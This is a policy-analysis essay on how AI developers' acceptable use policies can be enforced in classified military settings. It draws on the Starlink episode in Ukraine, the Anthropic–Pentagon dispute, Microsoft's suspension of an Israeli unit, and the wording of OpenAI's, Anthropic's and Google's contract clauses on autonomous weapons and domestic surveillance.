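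The best-known story about these limits was partly wrong. In September 2023 CNN and *The Washington Post*, citing Walter Isaacson's new biography of Musk, reported that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near Crimea the year before, as Ukrainian naval drones approached the Russian fleet. Musk replied that Starlink had never been active there and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it. Isaacson accepted this, and both outlets corrected their reports (Snopes, 2023). Isaacson also said he had mistakenly believed Musk made the policy on the night of the attack, when by Musk's account it already existed (Fortune, 2023).

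Musk first said he refused because agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", according to Fortune (2023). Days later he added that US sanctions prohibited the service in Crimea without government approval, a claim Snopes could not confirm with the Treasury. He also said he would have obeyed an order from the US president to turn it on, but that none came.

In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson while Ukraine was trying to retake the region in 2022. The story relied on three people familiar with the order, according to Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025). Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) reports that surveillance drones went dark and that artillery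 units that used Starlink for aiming struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official told Reuters that an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result. Ukraine later recaptured the town, according to Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*.

In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had taken steps to restrict Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones. Because this limited a whole category of use, it was closer to an acceptable use policy than to a veto over one attack, and SpaceX could enforce it technically.

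SpaceX could do all this because it operates the service. Ukraine owned or borrowed the terminals, but they were useless without SpaceX's satellites. The company decided where those satellites would provide a connection, and it did not need an officer's permission to change the coverage. Anthropic has similar control over its commercial service, but not over the copies of Claude on classified networks.

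Operating the service did not make SpaceX a good supervisor, however. By Musk's account, he learned of the Crimea attack because Ukraine asked for help with it. If the Reuters report is accurate, the Kherson shutdown cut off everyone in the area, whatever they were doing. A reviewer who could hold one suspicious request while an official decided on it would do far less damage. But the technical control that would let the reviewer hold one request might also let her employer cut off a whole command, and a government has to consider what a supplier could do as well as what it promises.

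Starlink is therefore better evidence for the Pentagon's fear of dependence than anything Anthropic did. It also supports Michael's argument about elected authority, because Ukrainians had not elected Musk or the US president whose order he said he would have followed. The Pentagon still included SpaceX in its classified AI agreements of May 2026. SpaceX's limits had affected a foreign army, and a developer has much less control over a model on the government's own network than a satellite operator has over its service. To have similar control, an AI developer would have to run the classified service itself, and the Pentagon would then depend on the developer much as Ukraine depended on SpaceX in 2022.

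## Why is an acceptable use policy hard to enforce in secret settings?

To enforce an acceptable use policy, a developer needs a rule that covers the use in question, and it must detect a breach, attribute it to a user, prove it and impose a sanction. If any of these five steps fails, the breach has no consequences. A company that sells its model over the internet can carry out all five itself. On a classified network, a developer can influence the wording of the rule, but the government or a contractor controls most of the other steps.

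### The five steps for two customers

Suppose a private security firm asks a commercial AI service to map the contacts of several hundred Americans who attended a protest, and an intelligence analyst gives the same task to the same developer's model on a classified network. The developer forbids both uses.

A commercial customer accepts the developer's public policy, which the developer wrote and can tighten. An analyst in a classified setting works under a version that the developer negotiated with the government or a contractor, and outsiders may not know what it permits. In February 2026, a Fox News report on the Maduro raid, carried by the radio station WFMD, said that Anthropic's guidelines prohibit violence, weapons development and surveillance. The version for the Pentagon's suppliers was looser than the commercial one, so it may have allowed what the public policy forbids, but a reader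 of the report could easily have concluded that the raid broke the rules.

Even people who have read the same policy can disagree about what it means. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official argued that it was often unclear which uses fell under Anthropic's two red lines. Arms control campaigner Peter Asaro gave Scientific American two possible explanations. Officials might honestly find surveillance hard to define now that AI can search huge collections of data, or they might want the forbidden uses and prefer not to admit it. In both cases, the customer can deny a breach without disputing the facts.

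The developer's classifiers may flag the security firm's request, and the developer's staff can then read the exchange. The developer learns of the analyst's request only if somebody tells it, such as the integrator, an employee at the site or a journalist. The analyst's colleagues might see the list of protesters every day, but their training presumably covers surveillance law and their agency's own rules, and they may never have read a supplier's policy.

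A developer can fairly easily identify who broke the policy on its commercial service, where each account has a name and a payment record, although employees may share a password or a thief may use the account. On a classified network, the government or the integrator knows who logged in, but the developer may know only that somebody used its model in a certain operation. The developer also needs to find out whether the user acted alone. If so, the user's commander might welcome a report, but if the user was following orders, the developer would be reporting the breach to the people who ordered it.

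The developer can usually prove the firm's breach from its own records, and it decides for itself whether that evidence is convincing. The firm can protest or sue, but its account may stay closed in the meantime. But the developer might have only a source's description of the analyst's breach. If the Pentagon denied that description, the developer could not check who was right.

The developer can also warn the firm, restrict its account or close it within minutes, but only the government or the integrator can suspend the analyst. A claim for damages would be of little use, because damages compensate for financial loss, and the list of protesters causes the developer none. When the government breaks a contract, American courts generally award money and seldom order an agency to change what it does.

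Ending the contract is therefore often the only remedy, and even that can be slow. Where the standard procurement rules apply, the supplier has to keep working during a dispute, and the Contract Disputes Act prescribes a process even for terminations. A standard clause for purchases through the General Services Administration bars suppliers from unilaterally suspending the government's rights unless the contract allows it.

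Because termination also ends every permitted use, an officer could reasonably assume that no developer would resort to it over one analyst's list.

### How a rule passes through an integrator

Many military users have no contract with the developer, so its policy has to reach them through other companies' agreements, which lawyers call a flow-down of terms. The developer puts the policy in its contract with the integrator, and the integrator promises to include it in its contract with the government. The government then has to tell its users.

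Anthropic's policy reached at least its platform partners, and at least one senior official had compared a particular use with the supplier's terms, or thought he had. In his March memo, quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Emil Michael complained that Anthropic had questioned a use "clearly permitted under the Terms of Service" in its contract with the prime contractor, the company that deals directly with the government. The ruling does not show whether the people typing the requests had ever seen those terms.

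A rule can become weaker at each stage. An integrator might promise only to make reasonable efforts to inform its customers of the rule, or the government might insist that its own terms override any that conflict with them. By the time the rule reaches the analyst, it may be a line in a training course or a notice that she clicks away when she logs in.

Passing the policy down through an integrator also makes it harder to hold anybody responsible for violations. A developer whose only contract is with the integrator generally cannot sue the Pentagon for breaking the policy. It could sue the integrator, but the integrator might truthfully reply that it passed on the rule and that an analyst ignored it. The developer would need the integrator to accept liability for its customer's conduct, and few contractors would do that for a customer they cannot control. Anthropic also had its own agreement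 with the Pentagon from July 2025, so it may have had a more direct way to enforce its policy for some uses.

Palantir would be better placed than Anthropic to notice a breach. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, said in an interview, "It's our stack that runs the LLMs" (Mathews, 2026, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*). Palantir has a privacy and civil liberties team of engineers, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, and a hotline through which employees can report work they consider unethical. If Anthropic could persuade Palantir to check for breaches of Anthropic's policy too, the privacy team would be an obvious place to start.

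Karp's views make that unlikely for military work. He favours limits on how domestic agencies use AI, and has suggested that technology companies agree on them together, but he told Mathews that the War Department should have "wide license". He also said the department was not planning to use the products on Americans. His assurance is some evidence, because he is closer to the systems than anyone at Anthropic, but the department is one of his company's most important customers.

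### What secrecy hides from journalists and courts

Journalists have found out that the military used a particular model, but this does not prove that the use broke the developer's policy. In Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), two sources said that US forces used Claude during the raid itself, not only to prepare for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did. To prove a breach, a reporter would need the request, the answer and the version of the policy that applied, and a source who handed over a classified request could go to prison.

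The Intercept obtained the Pentagon's AI contracts through a lawsuit, but the government had removed the descriptions of products and services added in later versions. It cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, which protects the companies' business information. The developers can therefore benefit from some of the secrecy that stops others from checking whether anybody follows their policies. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not answer the outlet's questions about their contracts.

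Courts have powers that journalists lack, but the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence from a lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security. In one contract dispute, the Navy had hired two manufacturers to develop a stealth aircraft, the A-12, for $4.8 billion. When they fell behind schedule, the government cancelled the contract and demanded about $1.35 billion back, according to Justia's *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011). The manufacturers argued in their defence that the government had failed to share knowledge they needed, but a lower court decided that too many of the relevant facts were secret for it to judge this claim.

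In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held that in such a case the court should leave both parties where they were on the day they filed suit. The justices reasoned that companies and the government both accept this risk when they sign a contract for secret work.

A developer that sued over the list of protesters could meet the same obstacle, because it would need the analyst's request as evidence and the government could refuse to release it. If the court then left the parties where they were, the model would still be running on the government's network. But if the developer had already stopped delivering new versions, the same principle might prevent the government from getting a court to order it to resume. The A-12 case concerned a contractor's defence, however, so it does not settle what would happen to a developer's claim. A judge might also find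 enough unclassified evidence to decide the case.

Judge Lin could rule on Anthropic's supply chain designation without finding out what any analyst had typed into the model, because the case depended on the government's public statements and the company's own technology.

### Multiplying the steps

To enforce the policy, the developer must succeed at every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. The figures in this example are assumptions, since nobody seems to have measured the real ones. Each figure is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have. The example starts with 10,000 breaches of a rule that clearly applies, so the first step always succeeds.

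| Step | Commercial service: assumed chance | Breaches left | Classified network: assumed chance | Breaches left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule covers the use | 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| The developer detects the breach | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.02 | 200 |
| It attributes the breach to a user | 0.9 | 4,500 | 0.5 | 100 |
| It proves the breach | 0.9 | 4,050 | 0.3 | 30 |
| It imposes a sanction | 0.8 | 3,240 | 0.2 | 6 |

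On the commercial service, 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 gives about 32% of breaches penalized. On the classified network, 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 gives 0.06%. A commercial user who breaks the rule is therefore 540 times as likely to be penalized as a user on the classified network.

Suppose the Pentagon let the developer's staff read enough logs to detect half of all breaches, as they do on the commercial service. The share of breaches sanctioned on the classified network would rise only to 1.5%, because the developer would detect 5,000 breaches and sanction 150. If detection stayed at 2% but every other step became as easy as on the commercial service, the share would be about 1.3%. Raising detection, proof and sanctions together to the commercial level would bring it to 18%. A developer that uses all its bargaining power to get access to logs could therefore detect many breaches it can do nothing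 about.

People who break a rule often do so more than once. If each breach carried an independent risk of sanction, a commercial user who committed ten would have a 98% chance of being sanctioned at least once. A user on the classified network would have to commit about 1,150 to face an even chance. In practice the risks are not independent, because secrecy that prevents the developer from proving one breach will probably prevent it from proving the next. But a large programme involves more people and leaves more traces than a single request, so outsiders are more likely to discover it.

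### The question about the Venezuela raid

After the Maduro raid, an Anthropic executive reportedly asked Palantir a question that looks like an attempt to detect a policy violation. A senior administration official told Axios that the question caused "real concerns" at the Pentagon. Two days later, Axios reported that an official thought the question implied disapproval, because US forces had shot people during the raid. According to Mathews, Michael later alleged that Palantir had told the Pentagon about the question.

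Anthropic denied this account. Its spokesperson said the company had not talked to the Pentagon about the use of Claude for specific operations, nor to Palantir or other partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

The two accounts may be closer than they sound, because an Anthropic executive could have asked a technical question that somebody at Palantir took for an objection. In a sworn declaration, Michael refers to a comment that an unnamed executive made to a software vendor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government did not explain in its record what the concern was. The concern could have been whether Claude was able to do the task, or whether the operation was legal or moral. Neither side appears to have published the executive's words.

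Anthropic's public position at the time suggested that its policy was working. Its spokesperson said that all use had to comply with the policy and that the company worked closely with its partners to ensure this. WFMD reported that a source familiar with the matter also told Fox News that Anthropic "has visibility into classified and unclassified usage".

The California court's later finding that the company had no direct visibility is better evidence than the unnamed source's account, because it relied on a sworn statement. The source may have meant that partners told Anthropic something about how the military used Claude. Anthropic's interests had also changed, because in February it had reason to reassure the public that somebody was checking, but in court it had to show that it could not interfere.

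If Anthropic did ask about the raid, it was using one of the few ways it had to detect a breach of its policy. The Pentagon's reaction would make any developer more hesitant to ask such questions, so future breaches may now be less likely to be detected.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of US operations in Iran, a missile strike killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab. When Dario Amodei was asked in a Bloomberg interview whether Claude had played a role, he said "we don't know exactly how these models were used". Manson and Chang report in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* that he nevertheless said the use had not violated Anthropic's policy. As of their June report, the Pentagon had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, and its investigation was still open.

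Amodei could say this without knowing Claude's role because the rule concerns who makes the decision. Anthropic prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, and he described the principle as "a human makes the final decision". If an officer approved the strike, Claude could have helped select the school as a target without any breach of the policy, even if the officer relied on Claude's answer and made a terrible mistake.

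But Amodei also said he thought the military had obeyed the principle in this case, and he had no independent way to check. US Central Command, which was using Claude within Maven, struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many officers presumably worked at the same time, so we cannot infer from this average how long anyone spent on each target. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, warned that targeting could become so fast that human approval was only a "rubber stamp". To find out whether this had happened at Minab, Anthropic would have needed to know what the officer saw, how long he looked at it and whether he could have said no.

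Amnesty International USA later said that there was still no further information about whether AI had contributed to the decision, and criticised Amodei for quickly shifting the blame to an unnamed human. Amodei was candid about what he did not know, but it would have been more careful to say that he knew of no breach and would probably not have heard if there had been one.

### How Microsoft acted against an Israeli unit

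In September 2025 Microsoft cut off services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry for breaking its terms, without reading any of the customer's files. On 6 August The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, had reported that the Israeli intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The collection had reached about 8,000 terabytes, according to CTech. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August.

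Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story (*Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, 2025). Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, contained information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services.

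Each of the five steps was possible in this case. Microsoft's standard terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so it had a public rule to cite. It learned of the breach from The Guardian. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. Once the journalists identified the unit and described the system, Microsoft knew which subscriptions to examine.

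The size of the collection made evidence easier to find. Someone has to pay to store thousands of terabytes, so Microsoft could check the allegation against its accounts without listening to any calls. It did not have to prove the case in court before acting, and Smith claimed only to have confirmed "elements" of the report. Because Microsoft ran the cloud, it could also disable some services and leave others in place, such as its cybersecurity work for Israel.

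Public pressure presumably helped too. Microsoft's employees had been protesting for months about its ties to Israel, and some had occupied Smith's office, CTech reported. Smith could explain the decision to them because the evidence came from the company's own records. A developer that learned about a breach from a classified log would have to keep it secret.

An AI developer would find it hard to repeat this on a secret American network. Its invoices might show how much the integrator paid, but an analyst's list of several hundred names would not visibly change the total. The developer would also have no subscription of its own to disable. It could come closest if it ran its own classified cloud and noticed that one command's usage had suddenly grown tenfold. It would then have a reason to ask questions, but it might not be entitled to an answer.

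Even Microsoft's sanction was limited. It was the first known time that a US technology company had withdrawn services from the Israeli military during the war in Gaza, but Microsoft's wider relationship with the military continued, according to a Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups called on Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses. A customer that loses one supplier can also move its data to another.

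### What a policy can do without enforcement

The calculation above counts only breaches that end in a sanction, so it leaves out people who obey the rule because it is a rule. Armed forces employ many people whose job is to make sure others follow instructions. If a contract forbids a use, a procurement officer may leave it out of the plans for a new system, and a military lawyer may advise against it. Suppose 1,000 users would otherwise have made a forbidden request and the policy dissuades 300 of them. This is again an assumption, but the policy would then prevent far more breaches than a developer could punish at a rate of six in 10,000.

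Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's policy influenced government work in this way. Officials told Semafor that contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies had asked the company to allow certain uses, including surveillance of US citizens, and that it had refused. The contractors could have used Claude without asking. Perhaps they asked because they took the policy seriously, or because they feared losing access to a commercial service that Anthropic could monitor. That fear would be weaker on a secret network, so a similar policy might have less influence there.

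The officials also complained that the policy used vague terms which Anthropic could interpret broadly, and they suspected the company of enforcing it selectively for political reasons. If a policy is too vague, even users who want to follow it can't tell what it forbids. Cautious users will give up permitted work, and others will choose whichever interpretation suits them.

The Pentagon's conduct also suggests that the policy mattered. Officials spent months trying to remove two restrictions that Anthropic could not enforce technically. A department that intended to ignore the restrictions would have had less reason to negotiate over them, though officials may have worried that Claude would refuse certain tasks, or objected on principle to a company setting rules for the armed forces. Phillips (2026), in *Pentagon gives AI firm ultimatum*, reported that officials on both sides said the Pentagon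 was not then considering fully autonomous weapons, which suggests the dispute was largely over who sets the rules.

A written rule also gives the developer a reason to withdraw that it can defend in public. When Microsoft disabled the Israeli subscriptions, it could cite terms that applied to every customer rather than an objection to one government. A developer that has agreed to every lawful use has no broken term to cite if it later finds one of those uses intolerable, and it could itself be in breach if it stopped supplying the model.

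## What do the contract clauses forbid?

OpenAI's published clauses mostly forbid what American law and Pentagon policy already forbid. The main exception is a sentence about tracking Americans, added in March 2026, and its scope is debatable. Anthropic's two prohibitions do not depend on the law, but their key terms are vague. Any reading of OpenAI's clauses is provisional, because unpublished definitions could change what they mean. OpenAI and the government had released only snippets of their agreement when The Intercept (2026) examined it in March, and the version released later is heavily redacted.

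### How the rules loosened

OpenAI's public terms banned all "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed the ban. It had clearly covered making a list of targets, though people could argue about whether it covered an army's payroll. A year later, Google dropped its ban on using its AI for surveillance or for technologies mainly meant to injure people, The Intercept reports. Anthropic kept a stricter policy for ordinary customers and wrote a looser one for the Pentagon's suppliers.

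The companies made those changes themselves. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth made looser terms a government requirement (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the Department of War to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave its acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

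OpenAI's old policy forbade some legal uses, but under an any-lawful-use clause, a developer can object only if a use is illegal, and the government's own lawyers are the first to decide that. The government can also change some of the rules that make a use illegal or improper. Hegseth's memorandum set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements that do not come from a statute. Pentagon directives are not statutes, but the memorandum does not specify whether the board could waive the rules on weapons.

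The Pentagon signed its agreement with OpenAI seven weeks after the memorandum. If officials were following Hegseth's instruction, they presumably believed that OpenAI's extra clauses did not forbid any lawful use.

### OpenAI's clause on weapons

The text OpenAI published lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". Each use must also meet operational requirements, which the military sets itself, and established safety and oversight protocols, which the text does not specify.

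The next sentence bars using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The word "independently" might exempt a system that a person watches and can interrupt, and "direct" might exempt software that finds and ranks targets but leaves the firing to something else. Similarly, OpenAI barred the system from taking over other "high-stakes decisions" only where existing rules require a human to approve them.

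OpenAI describes this prohibition more broadly than the published clause does. Its spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects the company's red lines, including no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". He did not mention the clause's qualifiers, though an unpublished clause may support his description.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

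OpenAI's contract cites one weapons policy, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous system is meant to attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is a weaker requirement than control over each attack. A commander who decides where to release a drone, how long it may search and what it may hit could satisfy it even if nobody approves the particular vehicle as a target.

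The directive also does not define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of human judgment depends on the situation.

The directive constrains weapons mainly through testing and senior review. The armed forces must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it, and lawyers must review it. Before formal development begins, an autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering (Emil Michael's post), and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before operational use, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research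 and engineering.

Several kinds of weapon do not need this senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships from sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects and an operator can intervene. These would probably include a system for shooting down the hypersonic missile in Michael's example.
- Similar weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels.
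- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapon systems.

OpenAI's clause therefore adds little to the directive. Once the senior officials have approved an autonomous weapon, there may be no remaining rule that "requires human control", in which case the ban would not apply. OpenAI could argue that requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" amounts to requiring human control. The clause would then forbid using OpenAI's model in a weapon that does not allow such judgment, but the directive already forbids that. The clause would still give OpenAI a contractual reason to leave if the Pentagon broke its own directive.

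OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because it deploys them only in the cloud, and such weapons would need a copy of the model on board. Cloud-only deployment is an obstacle for a drone that may lose its radio link, but a weapon with a working connection could receive its targets from a data centre. The directive mentions networked defences in which the weapon is not at the base it protects.

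### A target list approved in seconds

Suppose a model ranks 300 possible targets and an officer approves them all within an hour, averaging 12 seconds on each. The Pentagon is interested in AI for this kind of work. One project in Hegseth's memorandum is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

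OpenAI's clause probably permits the list. The officer decides, so the model does not direct a weapon independently, and his approval satisfies any rule that requires a human decision. The directive expressly classifies software as semi-autonomous when it identifies possible targets, points them out to operators and ranks selected ones but leaves the choice to an operator, so the senior review would not apply. Neither the clause nor the directive sets a minimum time for his decision.

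A planning program far from any missile may not be part of a weapon system, in which case the directive would not cover it. Just Security argues that it's unclear whether the directive would cover AI that proposes courses of action to commanders. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the software kill chain as a weapon system itself, which would bring the target list under the directive.

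The law of war still requires attackers to do what is feasible to check that a target is military. An officer who approves a strike on a school without checking the target may therefore break the law, and with it the contract's "all lawful purposes" term. But the violation would be his failure to take precautions, and OpenAI's clause would not add a stricter standard for checking the model's work.

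The procedure can change while the technology stays the same. Just Security describes drones from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. If a command dropped that step, the same drone would become an autonomous weapon and need the senior review.

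Even when a human chooses the target at the start, it can be unclear whether a weapon is autonomous. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent to attack a formation of tanks that scatters before the drones arrive. The directive allows an operator to select a specific formation but not a general type, such as every tank of one model. It does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt the individual tanks. If it may not, a swarm that does so is acting as an autonomous weapon, but OpenAI's clause would forbid the model's involvement only if another rule required human control.

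### Why buying personal data raised a separate question

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits government searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) regulates wiretaps and similar collection for intelligence. Both mostly concern information the government intercepts or forces someone to hand over. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location history from a phone company.

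Data brokers collect locations from phone apps and sell them. An agency that buys the data has not intercepted it or compelled anyone to hand it over. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data it bought. If the government's lawyers are right, an agency could use a model to analyse the data under a contract that allows every lawful purpose.

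OpenAI's original clause of 28 February did not clearly prevent this. It barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", consistent with existing surveillance law. A programme that covers millions of people is still constrained if it has a written purpose and an expiry date, and a government lawyer could argue that information anybody can buy is not private. The clause also banned domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other laws permit it.

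The additions of 2 March cover purchased data. The parties agreed that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. They also recorded the department's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The word "identifiable" matters because a location file that contains device numbers but no names can still reveal who owns a phone by showing the address where it spends every night.

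The first new sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so the Pentagon could argue that the ban goes no further than those laws, which may allow buying the data. OpenAI has the better argument, that the ban does go further, because the mention of purchased data would otherwise add almost nothing. This is probably the clearest case of a published clause that forbids something the government may consider lawful.

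OpenAI also announced that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services without a new agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives Sam Altman's condition as "a follow-on modification" to the contract, which sounds like a smaller step than a new agreement. The exclusion does not appear in the two sentences OpenAI published as the new contract language. It may not cover intelligence staff elsewhere in the department, and the February clause on "intelligence activities" suggests that some of them may use the system.

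### A location file that includes Americans

Suppose the intelligence staff of a regional command are looking for smugglers who supply a militia, and they buy the location history of two million phones that passed through a foreign port. About 40,000 of the phones belong to Americans, including sailors, tourists and dual nationals. The model picks out the 500 phones whose movements look most suspicious, and ten of those belong to Americans.

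OpenAI's clauses probably permit this search, because the staff have a foreign intelligence purpose and did not set out to track Americans. American surveillance law has long allowed something similar. Section 702 of FISA forbids the government from intentionally targeting Americans, but agencies still collect messages that Americans send to foreign targets, and can search for those messages later under certain rules. A Pentagon lawyer would probably read "intentionally" in the contract the same way. A stricter reading is possible, because the staff knew that Americans would be in the file, and some areas of law treat a result as intended if people know it is practically certain.

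If an analyst learns that ten of the phones belong to Americans and asks the model where the owners live and whom they meet, he is deliberately tracking them, which the March language forbids if the surveillance is domestic. If he never checks the owners' nationality, he can ask the same question about all 500 phones and deny that he deliberately tracked an American. The clause therefore gives his office a reason not to check. OpenAI could have avoided this by requiring the staff to identify Americans and remove their data before the analysis, but no published clause does so. OpenAI might never learn of even a clear breach.

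### Does the contract freeze today's law?

OpenAI claims that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". This would be a valuable protection, because the Pentagon would have to follow today's rules when using OpenAI's models even if it or Congress later loosened them.

The published wording supports the claim for only one document, Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites with its date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing. The phrases "all lawful purposes", "applicable law" and "Department policy" have no date, and a court could easily take them to mean the rules in force at the time of use. The contract also mentions the National Security Act of 1947 and the FISA Act of 1978, but the years are part of their names. Congress has amended both many times, and nobody seems to think the contract revives the original versions.

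Even if the contract fixed the directive at its 2023 wording, the limit would be weak, because that version includes the exemptions and the waiver. OpenAI may have agreed to a general clause that fixes every rule at its February 2026 wording, but it has not published one.

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned that this could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. The deadline was 3 September, and it's unclear whether the department has published a new version. If the update weakened the testing rules, OpenAI could argue from the date in its contract that the old rules still apply. If the update removed a requirement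 for human approval, the Pentagon could argue that "Department policy" no longer required human control, so the ban on directing weapons no longer applied.

Congress could also make the rules stricter. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate bill would require human supervision of autonomous weapons, a way to stop them and records of how they selected targets. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's defence bill would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment" when AI plans attacks, without specifying what that judgment would involve. OpenAI's undated phrases would help it here, because "all lawful purposes" would cover fewer uses as the law became stricter.

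### Who decides what is lawful?

No published clause specifies who settles disputes. Government lawyers will normally decide first whether an operation is lawful, and their opinions may be classified or protected by legal privilege. OpenAI could disagree and end the contract, but it might not know that an opinion existed.

A secret interpretation can give an ordinary word an unexpected meaning. After 2001, Congress let the government demand business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. A secret court accepted that this could cover the phone records of nearly everyone in the United States, because investigators might need to search them later. The public learned of this in 2013, through documents leaked by Edward Snowden, so a lawyer who read the law in 2012 would not have guessed what the government considered lawful. A federal appeals court rejected the interpretation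 in 2015.

The same could happen to "unconstrained", "deliberate" or "domestic". OpenAI was reassured by the Pentagon's position that mass domestic surveillance is illegal. But officials who believe a programme is legal are unlikely to call it mass domestic surveillance, so the two sides could agree on the principle and still disagree about which programmes it covers.

The White House memorandum has the same weakness. It bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", so it does not bar surveillance that the government has authorised and considers lawful. It also orders a classified annex, so some of the governing policy will be secret. The privacy group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's assurances about civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

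### Anthropic's two flat prohibitions

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised Anthropic's remaining limits as bans on "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Both bans apply regardless of what the law permits. Anthropic's policy would still forbid a vast domestic surveillance programme if Congress legalised it or a secret legal opinion found it lawful. The Pentagon objected to this independence from the law in the negotiations of early 2026.

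But Anthropic's flat ban on mass surveillance has its own gaps. The public wording sets no number for "mass", and people could reasonably disagree about whether a file about a foreign port that includes 40,000 Americans would qualify. Anthropic may define its terms in parts of its policy that are not public. The ban is also narrower than OpenAI's in one respect, because it does not cover deliberately tracking a single American.

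The table shows how the wording applies to both cases and to a stricter variant of each. The entries are judgments about the published text, not settled law.

| Use of the model | Any-lawful-use clause alone | OpenAI's published clauses | Anthropic's two prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer approves each ranked target in seconds | Allowed if the attacks are lawful | Probably allowed | Probably allowed, because a human makes the final decision |
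| An approved lethal weapon selects and attacks targets by itself | Allowed if lawful | Allowed unless another rule requires human control | Forbidden |
| A purchased foreign location file includes Americans | Allowed if the purchase and analysis are lawful | Probably allowed | Depends on the meaning of "mass" |
| An analyst deliberately tracks one American at home with purchased data | Allowed if lawful | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed |

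Anthropic's policy makes the most difference when nobody approves individual attacks, and OpenAI's when an analyst targets particular Americans.

### Contracts that restrain the supplier

Google's classified agreement is not public. According to press accounts, Google and the Pentagon agreed that the system should not be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. They also reportedly agreed that Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions.

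If these accounts are accurate, the phrase about oversight matters more than the prohibition before it. Neither the clause nor the directive defines "appropriate". If the phrase also applies to surveillance, the contract might allow a mass surveillance programme with an officer in charge. The veto wording would also make it harder for Google to claim a right to block a use the government considered lawful.

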